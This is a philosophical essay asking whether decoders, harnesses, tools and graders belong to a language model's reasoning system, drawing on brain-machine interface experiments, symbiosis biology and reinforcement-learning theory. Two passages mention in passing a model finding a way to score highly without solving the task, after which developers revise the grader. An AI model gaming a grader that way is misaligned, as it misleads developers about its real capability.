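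If only the first computer contains a single system, then whether something is a part depends on its past. This view has a precedent, since some philosophers think biological functions depend on the past. According to Ruth Millikan, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. An exact duplicate of a heart that came together by chance would pump blood but wouldn't have that function. By the same reasoning, the first computer's decoder might have the function of choosing tokens for these weights, while the second computer's would have none.

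Having a function is different from being a part, though. If an entire animal came together by chance, its heart would have no function in Millikan's sense, but it would still be part of the animal's body. Things outside a system can also have functions that serve it, as a saucepan serves a cook. Even if Millikan is right, history would determine the decoder's function, not which system it is part of.

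A historical criterion also makes strange distinctions between identical programs. Suppose one engineer copies a decoder file to a new server, and another writes the same program without knowing of the original. Both programs would produce the same answers in the same way from the same weights, but only the copy would have the history the criterion requires. That difference would not help anyone explain how either server reaches its answers.

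If both computers contain a single system, the way its parts interact now must unite them. Chalmers's definition of implementation supports this option, because it mentions only how a system's states cause one another. The year of training is then evidence that the parts work together, but not always good evidence. When researchers trained a model with the inference engine vLLM, the weights got worse at working with that engine. Wu and colleagues found that naive alternation made a model and its harness less compatible. Conversely, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suited different harnesses that neither company had made.

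Rupert similarly revised his own criterion to use present dispositions instead of history. The original version counted how often mechanisms had worked together. A critic pointed out that as people age, some tasks shift from areas at the back of the brain to areas nearer the front, so old records can include mechanisms that a person no longer uses. The revised criterion is based on what each mechanism *would* contribute in realistic situations now, and Rupert treats the past record as a rough guide to this.

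Parts can also adapt to each other over a long period and then no longer interact. During reinforcement learning, the weights adapt to the program that checks the answers. If the model finds a way to get a high score without solving the task, the developers can revise the program, and the weights then adapt to the new version. This cycle can repeat for months. But the checking program isn't running when a user later asks about the weather in San Francisco, so it does none of the reasoning behind the answer.

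## What do brain-machine interfaces and symbioses show?

Neuroscientists and biologists have long studied pairs that adapt to each other. A brain-machine interface lets a person or animal move a cursor or robotic arm using brain activity alone, and both the brain and the interface's software can learn. Species that live in symbiosis may also evolve to suit each other. If premise 4 is right, such a pair should form a single system whenever each part does badly with any other partner.

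### A monkey learns a fixed decoder

A brain-machine interface records the firing of some neurons, and a program that neuroscientists call a decoder converts the firing rates into movement. It does a different job from a language model's decoder. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, gave two macaques decoders that stayed the same for up to 19 days. One decoder used 15 neurons and the other 10.

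The researchers built each decoder by recording the motor cortex while the monkey moved its arm, then fitting a linear formula that predicted shoulder and elbow angles from the neurons' firing. Then they restrained the arm, and the monkey had to use neural activity to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets.

The monkey whose decoder used 15 neurons improved until about day 8 and then performed steadily. Over the following days, 14 of those neurons kept the same preferred direction, the direction of movement for which a neuron fires most. The monkey was also accurate from the first minutes of each session, as if recalling a skill. The whole group of neurons seemed to matter, because accuracy fell by more than half when the researchers removed three from the decoder's input.

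Ganguly and Carmena then swapped the decoder for one they had fitted to a new recording of arm movements. Two decoders made this way can predict arm movements equally well while weighting individual neurons differently. Performance dropped in both monkeys and recovered quickly when the researchers restored the old decoder, as premise 3 describes.

But when one monkey practised with both decoders every day, it mastered the new one by the fourth day, getting 97.5% of trials right with one decoder and 99% with the other. Nine of the 15 neurons had different preferred directions under the two decoders, and the old pattern remained intact. The new decoder was therefore no worse than the old one, and the first day's loss came from a mismatch between the new decoder and the monkey's neural activity, which practice removed.

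The monkeys could even learn a decoder that had no relation to natural movement. The researchers shuffled a decoder's weights among 41 neurons so that it could no longer predict the arm's movements. The monkey using it still got an average of 94% of trials right from day 3 to day 8. Retraining the decoder every day, however, prevented a stable pattern from forming.

Only the brain adapted in these experiments, so they parallel premise 1 but not premise 2. There is also some doubt about how the brain changed. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, a commentary with the same title as the original paper, Lebedev (2017) points out that a neuron's preferred direction depends partly on the decoder. When a neuron's firing moves the cursor $a$ units to the right and $b$ units up, the neuron will appear to prefer the direction $(a, b)$ even if its firing is noise.

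Neurons that fire together complicate this further. If a second neuron fires at $K$ times the rate of the first, plus some noise, the first neuron's apparent preference is

$$(a_1 + K a_2,\; b_1 + K b_2)$$

For example, if the first neuron pushes the cursor one unit right, the second pushes it three units up, and $K$ is 1, then the first neuron's preferred direction appears to be (1, 3). That is mostly upwards, although the decoder never uses this neuron to move the cursor up. Lebedev finds it very convincing that the monkeys learned to use a fixed decoder, but is less convinced by the account of what changed in their brains. The difficulty of separating the brain's pattern from the decoder's is a measurement problem, not a sign that the two form one system, and Lebedev suggests ways to reduce it, such as using a simpler decoder.

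### When the decoder also learns

In an experiment published in 2014, Amy Orsborn and colleagues let both the brain and the decoder adapt. According to the reading notes *Closed-loop decoder adaptation shapes neural plasticity for skillful neuroprosthetic control* (2015), software first adjusted the decoder while a monkey used it, until the monkey could move the cursor across the whole workspace. The researchers then stopped the adjustments so that most further improvement would have to come from the brain. They adjusted the decoder again only when performance dropped or the recorded neurons changed.

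The monkeys' control of the cursor gradually became more accurate and then levelled off. For comparison, the researchers adapted a decoder from a new starting point each day, using different neurons. The monkeys could still do the task well, but their movements didn't improve from day to day. The writer of the notes wants more detail before accepting the conclusion, because restarting each day changes the decoder abruptly. The change of neurons could also explain part of the difference.

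Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023) review this and later work in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*. They call a brain and decoder that change together a "coadaptive system". They conclude that adjusting the decoder occasionally allows lasting skill, while retraining it completely every day disrupts learning. They also report that models of such systems can become unstable when the brain and the algorithm learn at badly matched speeds.

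When the decoder adapts as well, the brain's activity changes less, so the amount that either one changes is a poor guide to how well the two fit together. One side may even stop adapting altogether. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* tested people using signals recorded from the scalp. Their brain activity adapted to a fixed program for classifying the signals, but not to one that was constantly refitted to their current activity.

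Results from people with implanted electrodes vary. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* followed a person with tetraplegia who learned to type through an interface. Typing speed rose with practice while the decoder's performance stayed level, so the improvement seems to have come from the person. In *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, however, the brain activity for different fingers changed very little over weeks of use. The participant knew which fingers the interface tended to confuse, but didn't make the signals for those fingers more distinct. She received feedback only after each attempt, which may have limited her learning. Her interface still worked, so a decoder can function without much adaptation by the brain.

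When the user and decoder both change, it can be hard to tell what each contributed. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, makes this criticism of a study in which people controlled an adapting interface with muscle signals. The study's method recovers how the user and decoder change together, but in general doesn't show how the user adapts.

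A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let $u_t$ be the user's behaviour in session $t$ and $d_t$ the decoder's setting. The user's next step depends partly on habit, with strength $A$, and partly on the decoder, with strength $B$:

$$u_{t+1} = A u_t + B d_t$$

If the decoder always matches the user, so that $d_t = u_t$, this becomes $u_{t+1} = (A + B)\,u_t$. An experimenter who measures $A + B = 0.8$ can't tell a user who ignores the decoder ($A = 0.8$, $B = 0$) from one who responds to it ($A = 0.5$, $B = 0.3$).

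Neuroscientists can't copy a monkey's brain as it was on the first day, but AI researchers can largely avoid this difficulty by copying a model's weights, freezing one copy and changing only the harness around it.

### Is the decoder part of the motor system?

Neuroscientists sometimes describe the decoder as part of a circuit. In *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*, Orsborn and Carmena (2013) write that interfaces create circuits for action that are "distinct from the natural sensorimotor apparatus". They also call the mapping from neurons to cursor a "neuroprosthetic circuit". On this view, the decoder is part of a circuit that produces movement but not part of the natural motor system. The O&P EDGE (2009), a trade magazine, compared Ganguly and Carmena's decoder to a simplified spinal cord.

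These descriptions are based on the decoder's position between the neurons and the cursor, which doesn't depend on learning. The decoder was already there on the first day, when the monkey was clumsy, and the shuffled decoder was there before the monkey could use it well.

In *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, Zippi, You and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the recordings from the 2009 monkeys, comparing the neurons that fed the decoder with others in the same areas. As the monkeys learned, the recorded neurons fired in a more coordinated way, mainly because of changes among those that fed the decoder. The effect was statistically clear in only one of the two monkeys. The neurons that fed the decoder had been chosen arbitrarily, and the two groups did not differ in function at first, which is some evidence that the connection to the decoder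 came before the adaptation.

Lebedev comes closer to premise 4 in saying that changes in the brain help cause the "embodiment" of a prosthesis, that is, its incorporation into the body. As with Clark's macaques, only the brain has to change for this to happen.

The case for including a language model's decoder in the reasoning system can likewise rest on its position. But a component can qualify more easily as part of a motor system than as part of a reasoning system. Carrying a command from the brain to a muscle is motor work, even if the carrier has no part in deciding where to move. People disagree about whether turning scores into tokens is reasoning work.

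### Mitochondria and yucca moths

The mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases energy from food, is the best biological example of two organisms becoming one. *The Symbiosome* reports that mitochondria descend from bacteria that another microbe engulfed between 2.2 and 1.5 billion years ago. They have since lost most of their genes. Kelly (2021), in *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, reports that mitochondria and chloroplasts, which have a similar origin, carry fewer than 5% of the genes found in living relatives of their ancestors.

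Many of the genes missing from mitochondria were lost entirely, and others moved to the cell's nucleus. The cell now makes proteins from the moved genes and sends those proteins into the mitochondria. Kelly argues that moving a gene saves energy because a cell contains different numbers of copies of the mitochondrial and nuclear genomes. For most of the genes that moved, this saves more energy than importing the protein uses.

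Flowers and their pollinators have also adapted to each other but remain separate organisms. Yucca plants and yucca moths are an extreme example. The female moth gathers pollen, places it in a flower and lays her eggs there, and her caterpillars eat some of the seeds. Many yuccas have no other effective pollinator, and the caterpillars have no other food, so replacing either species with a different one would be disastrous for both. Premise 4 implies that the plant and the moth are one system. In an ecological sense they are, but nobody thinks the moth is part of the plant.

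Biologists who classify organelles, the working parts of cells, have considered this inference. *What's in a name?* describes a widely accepted test by Cavalier-Smith and Lee, under which a former symbiont counts as an organelle if some of its genes have moved to the host's nucleus and the host sends the resulting proteins back. It also reports the biologist Sitte's view that no single one of coevolution, living inside the host's cells, being unable to live apart, or transferring genes is enough to make a symbiont an organelle. Sitte's view doesn't strictly refute premise 4, which combines coevolution with dependence. But the yucca and its moth coevolved and depend on each other, and they are still two organisms.

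*Organellar Evolution* argues that symbionts and organelles lie on a continuum, and describes Archibald and Keeling's broader criteria, which cover genetic integration, shared metabolism, and whether the symbiont divides in step with the host's cell. *In the beginning was the word* goes further, arguing that mitochondria should still count as bacteria, since some symbiotic bacteria are also deeply integrated with their hosts. Even if that is right, it settles only what mitochondria descend from, and a bacterium could still be a working part of a cell.

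### Is an animal one individual with its microbes?

An animal's gut and skin contain many microbes, some of which help it digest food or resist disease. Some biologists call the animal and its microbes together a holobiont, and their combined genes a hologenome. *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years*, by the originators of the concept, treats the holobiont as a level of selection. Natural selection would then favour whole combinations of host and microbes. A defender of premise 4 might similarly say that training selects a network together with its code.

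The biologists Moran and Sloan (2015), in *The Hologenome Concept*, object that a close, ancient and mutually helpful association doesn't show that the microbes evolved to benefit their host. Similar microbes in closely related animals also don't show that the microbes and animals evolved together. Selection on a whole community sometimes occurs, but they think biologists need evidence for it in each case.

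Shared reproduction matters because selection can favour a combination only if it lasts. If a parent passes its particular microbes to its offspring with probability $v$ in each generation, the chance that a line of descent keeps them for ten generations is $v^{10}$. This is about 90% when $v$ is 0.99 and about 0.1% when $v$ is 0.5. Mitochondria stay with the lineage because they pass from mother to offspring in the egg. Many microbes, however, move between hosts. *What is the hologenome concept of evolution?* gives the example of skin microbes that spend part of their lives on a whale and part in the open sea, which makes it hard to say whether they belong to the whale's holobiont.

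Another criterion is whether the partners' interests align. A gut microbe can spread to other hosts, so what helps the microbe reproduce may not help the animal. Yucca moth caterpillars eat seeds that the plant could have used to reproduce. By contrast, a mitochondrion has far fewer chances to reproduce if its host doesn't.

A third criterion is loss of independent function. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* counts symbionts as agents because they can change their surroundings through mechanisms they control internally, and holds that mitochondria no longer qualify. A host that restricts how its symbionts move weakens their independence and helps turn the association into a collective with its own identity.

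*Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* takes a middle position, arguing that holobionts are very unlikely to be units of selection but are still units of cooperation. The dispute continues, and the review *The hologenome concept and its implications for animal breeding* suggests that each description may be right in different circumstances. So biologists can agree that a host and its microbes work together, and often adapt to each other, but disagree about whether they form one individual.

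The table applies some of these criteria to the pairs.

| Pair | Both have adapted | Reproduced together | Can manage with another partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and mitochondria | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Yucca and yucca moth | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Animal and its microbes | In some cases | In some cases | In some cases |
| Brain and cursor decoder | In some experiments | No | Yes, with practice |
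| Weights and harness | In some experiments | Only if developers ship both | Usually, with some loss |

Shared reproduction separates the first two rows, while adaptation and dependence don't. But shared reproduction would be a strange test for control code, since a pacemaker helps keep a heart beating even though it isn't inherited. The biologists' criteria are mostly about what counts as one organism or one unit in evolution, whereas neuroscientists include the decoder in a circuit because of what it does when the cursor moves. Whether control code helps carry out reasoning is closer to the neuroscientists' question.

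### Where the comparisons fail

A brain keeps learning, while a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed. The monkey mastered a second decoder in four days. A model whose score drops in a new harness will do about as badly four days later unless someone retrains it or changes the harness. It can use its context to adjust within a run, but it loses that adjustment once the context is gone.

A swap therefore causes a temporary loss in a monkey but a lasting one in a model. The model's loss lasts because its weights are fixed, and it would last just as long if the old harness had never changed to suit them. So the lasting loss is not evidence that the weights are more closely tied to their code.

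Interfaces also need repeated adjustment because the signals that electrodes pick up drift over time, and *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics* describes continuous recalibration as essential for everyday use. Weights stored on a disk don't drift, so once developers have tuned a harness to them, neither has to change again. All the mutual adaptation can be over before release. Dadarlat and colleagues use "coadaptive system" for a brain and decoder that are still changing together, and most deployed models don't fit that description.

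The comparison with mitochondria fails for a different reason. A cell makes most of the proteins its mitochondria need, whereas weights don't normally make any part of the software that runs them. AutoDeco is a partial exception because its network sets its own temperature and top-p threshold, but engineers still wrote the code and decide which weights to load into it. They can also run the same weights in many harnesses at once, so weights and a harness that adapted to each other during training need not stay together afterwards.

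## Which pieces of control code would be included?

The control code is a collection of programs with very different histories, although the argument treats it as one thing. Some of the programs stay fixed during training, others vary, and engineers have revised only a few to suit particular weights. If mutual adaptation is the test for belonging to the reasoning system, each program has to pass it separately.

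### From the random draw to the tools

The random draw is the weakest candidate for inclusion. Every rollout uses new random numbers, so the weights can't adapt to any particular sequence, and nobody rewrites a random number generator to suit a model. Swapping one good generator for another doesn't change the probability of any answer.

Temperature has a slightly stronger case for inclusion, because developers usually fix it during training and may try several values on the finished model. But models trained by reinforcement learning mostly work well over a wide range of temperatures, and they don't always do best at their training temperature.

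Truncation rarely changes to suit the weights, though AutoDeco's learned thresholds are an exception. Even a perfect fit between the two would prove little. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, imagines a network that always gives the words "foo" and "bar" a combined probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% over sensible words. A decoder that discards "foo" and "bar" would produce nearly normal text. With ordinary sampling, the chance that ten tokens in a row avoided both words would be $0.01^{10}$, or one in $10^{20}$. The network depends almost totally on the truncation rule to produce sensible text, yet the rule only deletes two words. Shiller sees no reason to think this network lacks any cognition that a normal one has.

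The stop rule is a stronger candidate for inclusion. Training teaches a model when to produce the special token that ends a message, and a length limit can strongly affect how long its answers become. Engineers sometimes adjust the rule to the model as well. *s1*, for example, blocked the token that ended its model's reasoning.

The tool-call parser, which recognises a call and extracts its details, is distinct from the format it reads. Any program that reads OpenAI's harmony format correctly can replace another without affecting the answers. A parser for a different format might reject every call, but a short program that translated between the formats could fix this without changing the weights. Dependence on the format can therefore be total but easy to work around. Kuaishou varied its formats during training to reduce this dependence.

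Replacing the context manager has produced the largest losses, especially for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Lost information probably explains much of that drop, though OpenAI designed its context features for its own models. The hooks in HarnessAdapt-RL, which add messages to the context, are a clearer example of code that changed in response to a model's behaviour.

Engineers mostly repair the tool executor in ways that would help any model. But replacing an executor can affect models differently, as it did with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra because PI had no time limit.

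The tools themselves vary most in whether they would be included. A weather service doesn't change to suit a model's weights, but the custom tools and hooks in HarnessAdapt-RL helped the weights trained with them slightly more than they helped other weights.

| Component | During training | Changed to suit the weights? | Effect of replacing it | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | New numbers every time | No | None with another good generator | No |
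| Temperature | Usually fixed | Sometimes, after training | Small over a wide range, though greedy choice makes some models loop | Barely |
| Truncation | Fixed or switched off | Rarely | Usually small | Barely |
| Stop rule | Special token fixed, length limit set by developers | Sometimes | Early cut-offs lose answers | Perhaps |
| Tool-call parser | Fixed, or varied on purpose | Little evidence | None if the format stays the same, possibly total failure if not | Unclear |
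| Context manager | Fixed, or varied on purpose | In some products and experiments | Up to 80 points, partly from lost information | Sometimes |
| Tool executor | Fixed, sometimes with added faults | Little evidence | Depends on its quality and the model's habits | No |
| Tools | Usually fixed, occasionally revised | In a few experiments | Up to 7.7 points for custom tools and hooks together | Only custom tools |

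The decoder does badly on mutual adaptation, and a custom tool that the model calls twice in an hour does much better. This order is nearly the reverse of what one would expect, because the loop needs a choice of token at every step, which makes the decoder seem like the best candidate for a part of the reasoning.

### The textbook boundary

Reinforcement learning already has a rule for separating an agent from its environment. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018, chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes"), places anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily in its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent, as are a person's muscles and skeleton. The reward calculation is also outside, even if it happens in the same body, because it defines the agent's task. The boundary is the limit of the agent's absolute control, which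 may be much narrower than its knowledge, as when someone knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but cannot solve it.

The rule seems to exclude the decoder when applied strictly to a language model. The network can make a token very likely, but it can't pick the token or change a temperature that an engineer has set. In the gradient calculation, however, the decoder is part of the policy and the tool results are not.

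The disagreement comes from different definitions of the agent's action. If the action is a list of scores, the decoder is part of the environment. If the action is a token, the decoder is part of the policy, and if it is a complete message, the policy includes both the decoder and the stop rule.

Sutton and Barto say that choosing the states, actions and rewards determines the boundary between agent and environment, and that different purposes call for different boundaries. In one exercise, they ask whether to define a driver's actions as muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the forces that turn the tyres, or decisions about where to go. They then ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer or whether it is a free choice.

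The boundary can also move. Gupta's *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding. AutoDeco might be an example, since training gives the network control over its own temperature.

The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* distinguishes a command from the action that results. An agent may order paper and not get it because the shop has sold out. The same distinction applies to tool calls. The network and decoder write the text of the call, but what happens next depends on the parser, the executor and the tool.

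The formal boundary between agent and environment can differ from the boundary of the body or the mind. Muscles are outside the formal agent but inside the body. Sutton and Barto also allow states to be entirely mental and actions to consist of choosing what to think about, so part of someone's mind could be part of the environment.

### Tokenizers, graders and users

The argument may also include far too much, because the weights adapt to many things besides the control code. The tokenizer, which splits text into numbered tokens, is an extreme case. If someone renumbered its vocabulary at random, the model would read and write nonsense, a worse failure than most harness swaps cause.

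The weights also adapt to numerical kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. Small differences between two engines' arithmetic were enough to ruin some training runs. The weights adapt to the language interpreter as well, so a model that learned to write current Python would produce many programs that crash under Python 2. Training also fits the weights to the grader (the program that scores answers) and, when developers train on real requests, to users' habits.

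A defender of the argument could try to exclude these by counting only things that have also changed to suit the weights, or only things that are active during a run.

| Candidate | Weights adapt to it | Changes to suit the weights | Active during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Numerical kernels | Slightly | No | Yes |
| Python interpreter | Yes | No | When called |
| Grader | Yes | Sometimes | No |
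| Users' habits | Often | Yes | Yes, through their messages |
| Random draw | Only in general | No | Yes |
| Custom tool | Yes | Yes | When called |

Requiring mutual adaptation excludes the tokenizer from the reasoning system, because developers normally build it before they train the weights. It also excludes the Python interpreter, because the people who maintain Python don't revise it for one model. It probably excludes the kernels too. Engineers tune them to the size and layout of a network, but the same kernels then work with any weights that have that layout. The requirement does include the grader, because developers revise it when a model finds a way to cheat. It also includes users, because they learn which requests a particular model handles well. But it excludes the random draw that chooses the next word.

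Requiring a component to be active during a run excludes the grader. On its own, though, this requirement would again include the tokenizer and everything else that has to be running, even the fan that cools the processor. Combining it with mutual adaptation leaves custom tools, some context managers and the user. In a long coding session, for example, a user may correct the plan every few steps, using phrases that have worked with that model before. Some theorists of distributed cognition would count the user as part of the process, but few people who say that a harness is part of an AI's reasoning system mean to include the user.

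The defender could exclude the fan by requiring a part to do some of the computation, not merely be switched on. This requirement is sensible, but it replaces mutual adaptation as the test for which parts to include. A custom tool and an off-the-shelf tool that carry out the same step both meet the requirement.

The last reply available to a defender is that everything on the list belongs to the system to some degree. The tokenizer is then a problem again, because replacing it does more damage than replacing almost anything else. The defender would also need to measure the degree. The obvious measure is how many points a model loses when a part is replaced, but that depends on the replacement and the task. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, scored slightly lower on Terminal-Bench in a generic harness than in its developer's, but clearly higher on DeepSWE. By this measure, the developer's harness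 would belong to the system to a slight degree for command-line tasks and to a negative degree for long programming tasks.

### When a model has learned many harnesses

Treating membership in the system as a matter of degree also makes the system's boundary depend, oddly, on how the model was trained. A model trained in more harnesses should lose less performance when one replaces another, so each harness counts less as part of the system.

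Suppose one copy of a model trains in a single harness and scores 30 points lower in any other, while a second copy trains in ten harnesses and scores only 3 points lower in any other. Under premise 4, the harness seems to be part of the first copy's reasoning system but hardly part of the second's. Yet if both copies solve a task with the same tool calls, the harness runs the same code in the same order for each. If developers later trained the first copy in nine more harnesses, its original harness would mostly stop being part of that copy's reasoning system, even though the harness itself had not changed.

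A defender could reply that the system includes whichever harness is running, since even the second copy can't use tools without one. But adaptation would then no longer determine what is included, because a harness the weights were never trained with would also count.

It can make sense for the boundary to depend on training. Harness-S moved some of the work from specialised harnesses into the weights, so a boundary based on which parts do the work should move too.

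In the ten-harness example, the only change is how hard it is to make a swap. Moving the boundary for that reason confuses how hard a part is to replace with whether it is a part. Someone who can add only with an abacus depends on it more than someone who can also add on paper, but the abacus does the same job for both of them when they use it.

### Where philosophers say the system ends

Philosophers of AI usually ask which entity would have beliefs or experiences, and rarely ask whether a particular program would be part of it. Shiller does in his article for Rethink Priorities, where he calls the sampler (the decoder) a simple script that "utilizes but doesn't constitute the relevant mind". His reasons are that people write samplers by hand, that samplers contain no learned weights, and that anyone can change them partway through a text without adjusting the model. He adds that a model's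 initial training doesn't need a sampler.

That last point is weaker for reasoning models because reinforcement learning needs a sampler, as Shiller acknowledges for training on human feedback. The other reasons still apply. But Shiller also lists stranger samplers, including one that asks a focus group to pick each continuation. In that case, some of the thinking behind the answer would surely be the group's. His verdict therefore seems right for a standard sampler because it does so little, but it may not extend to an elaborate method such as power sampling.

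The answer may also depend on which mental ability is in question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein tend to think that questions about representing the world are mainly about the language model, while questions about dispositions to act are about the chatbot, which developers build by sampling from the model. On this view, the decoder matters more to what the system does than to what it represents. They argue that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

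Chalmers's view probably gives the context manager the most importance. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), he identifies what we talk to with a virtual instance when a single model handles the conversation, and with a thread when several models take turns. He calls these threads "conversation-based memory threads". A context manager controls what the next model in the thread receives, so it could help hold the thread together, but his definition doesn't imply that it also does some of the thinking.

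*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) distinguishes a trained sequence model from an "engineered control stack", in which models work with memory, schedulers and tools. It defines a candidate for consciousness separately, as a particular physical process. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses six ways of framing an AI's self, one of which, the "Scaffolded/Situated system", seems to include the surrounding software.

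Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a separate computation produces each token, and that a pause of any length between two tokens would not change the text. He sets reasoning and tool use aside, however, so his account doesn't cover harnesses. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that processors often interweave the computations for many chats. If those computations could produce consciousness, he thinks one cluster of processors might contain many minds or at most one, and he finds no clear way to decide.

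Beckmann and Butlin treat what happens inside the network as most important. As a model reads or writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, and later forward passes draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 tokens uses 64,000 of these links, each carrying 128 numbers. That is about 8.2 million numbers, compared with the 17 bits in a token. But the same weights can rebuild essentially the whole cache from the text, so deleting it has almost no effect beyond the time needed to rebuild it.

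Servers routinely rebuild the cache when a conversation moves from one machine to another. The new machine recreates nearly the same internal states by running the network over the existing text, without resampling the tokens the first machine generated. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of Claude writing a line to rhyme with "grab it". A feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the line's first word, and rebuilding the cache would restore that plan without sampling any tokens.

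The mind-like states that interest Beckmann and Butlin can therefore exist without a working sampler, at least for existing text. The sampler still affects which text gets written. In the original run, a different draw early in the line could have led Claude to a different rhyme, and every later state would have depended on that rhyme.
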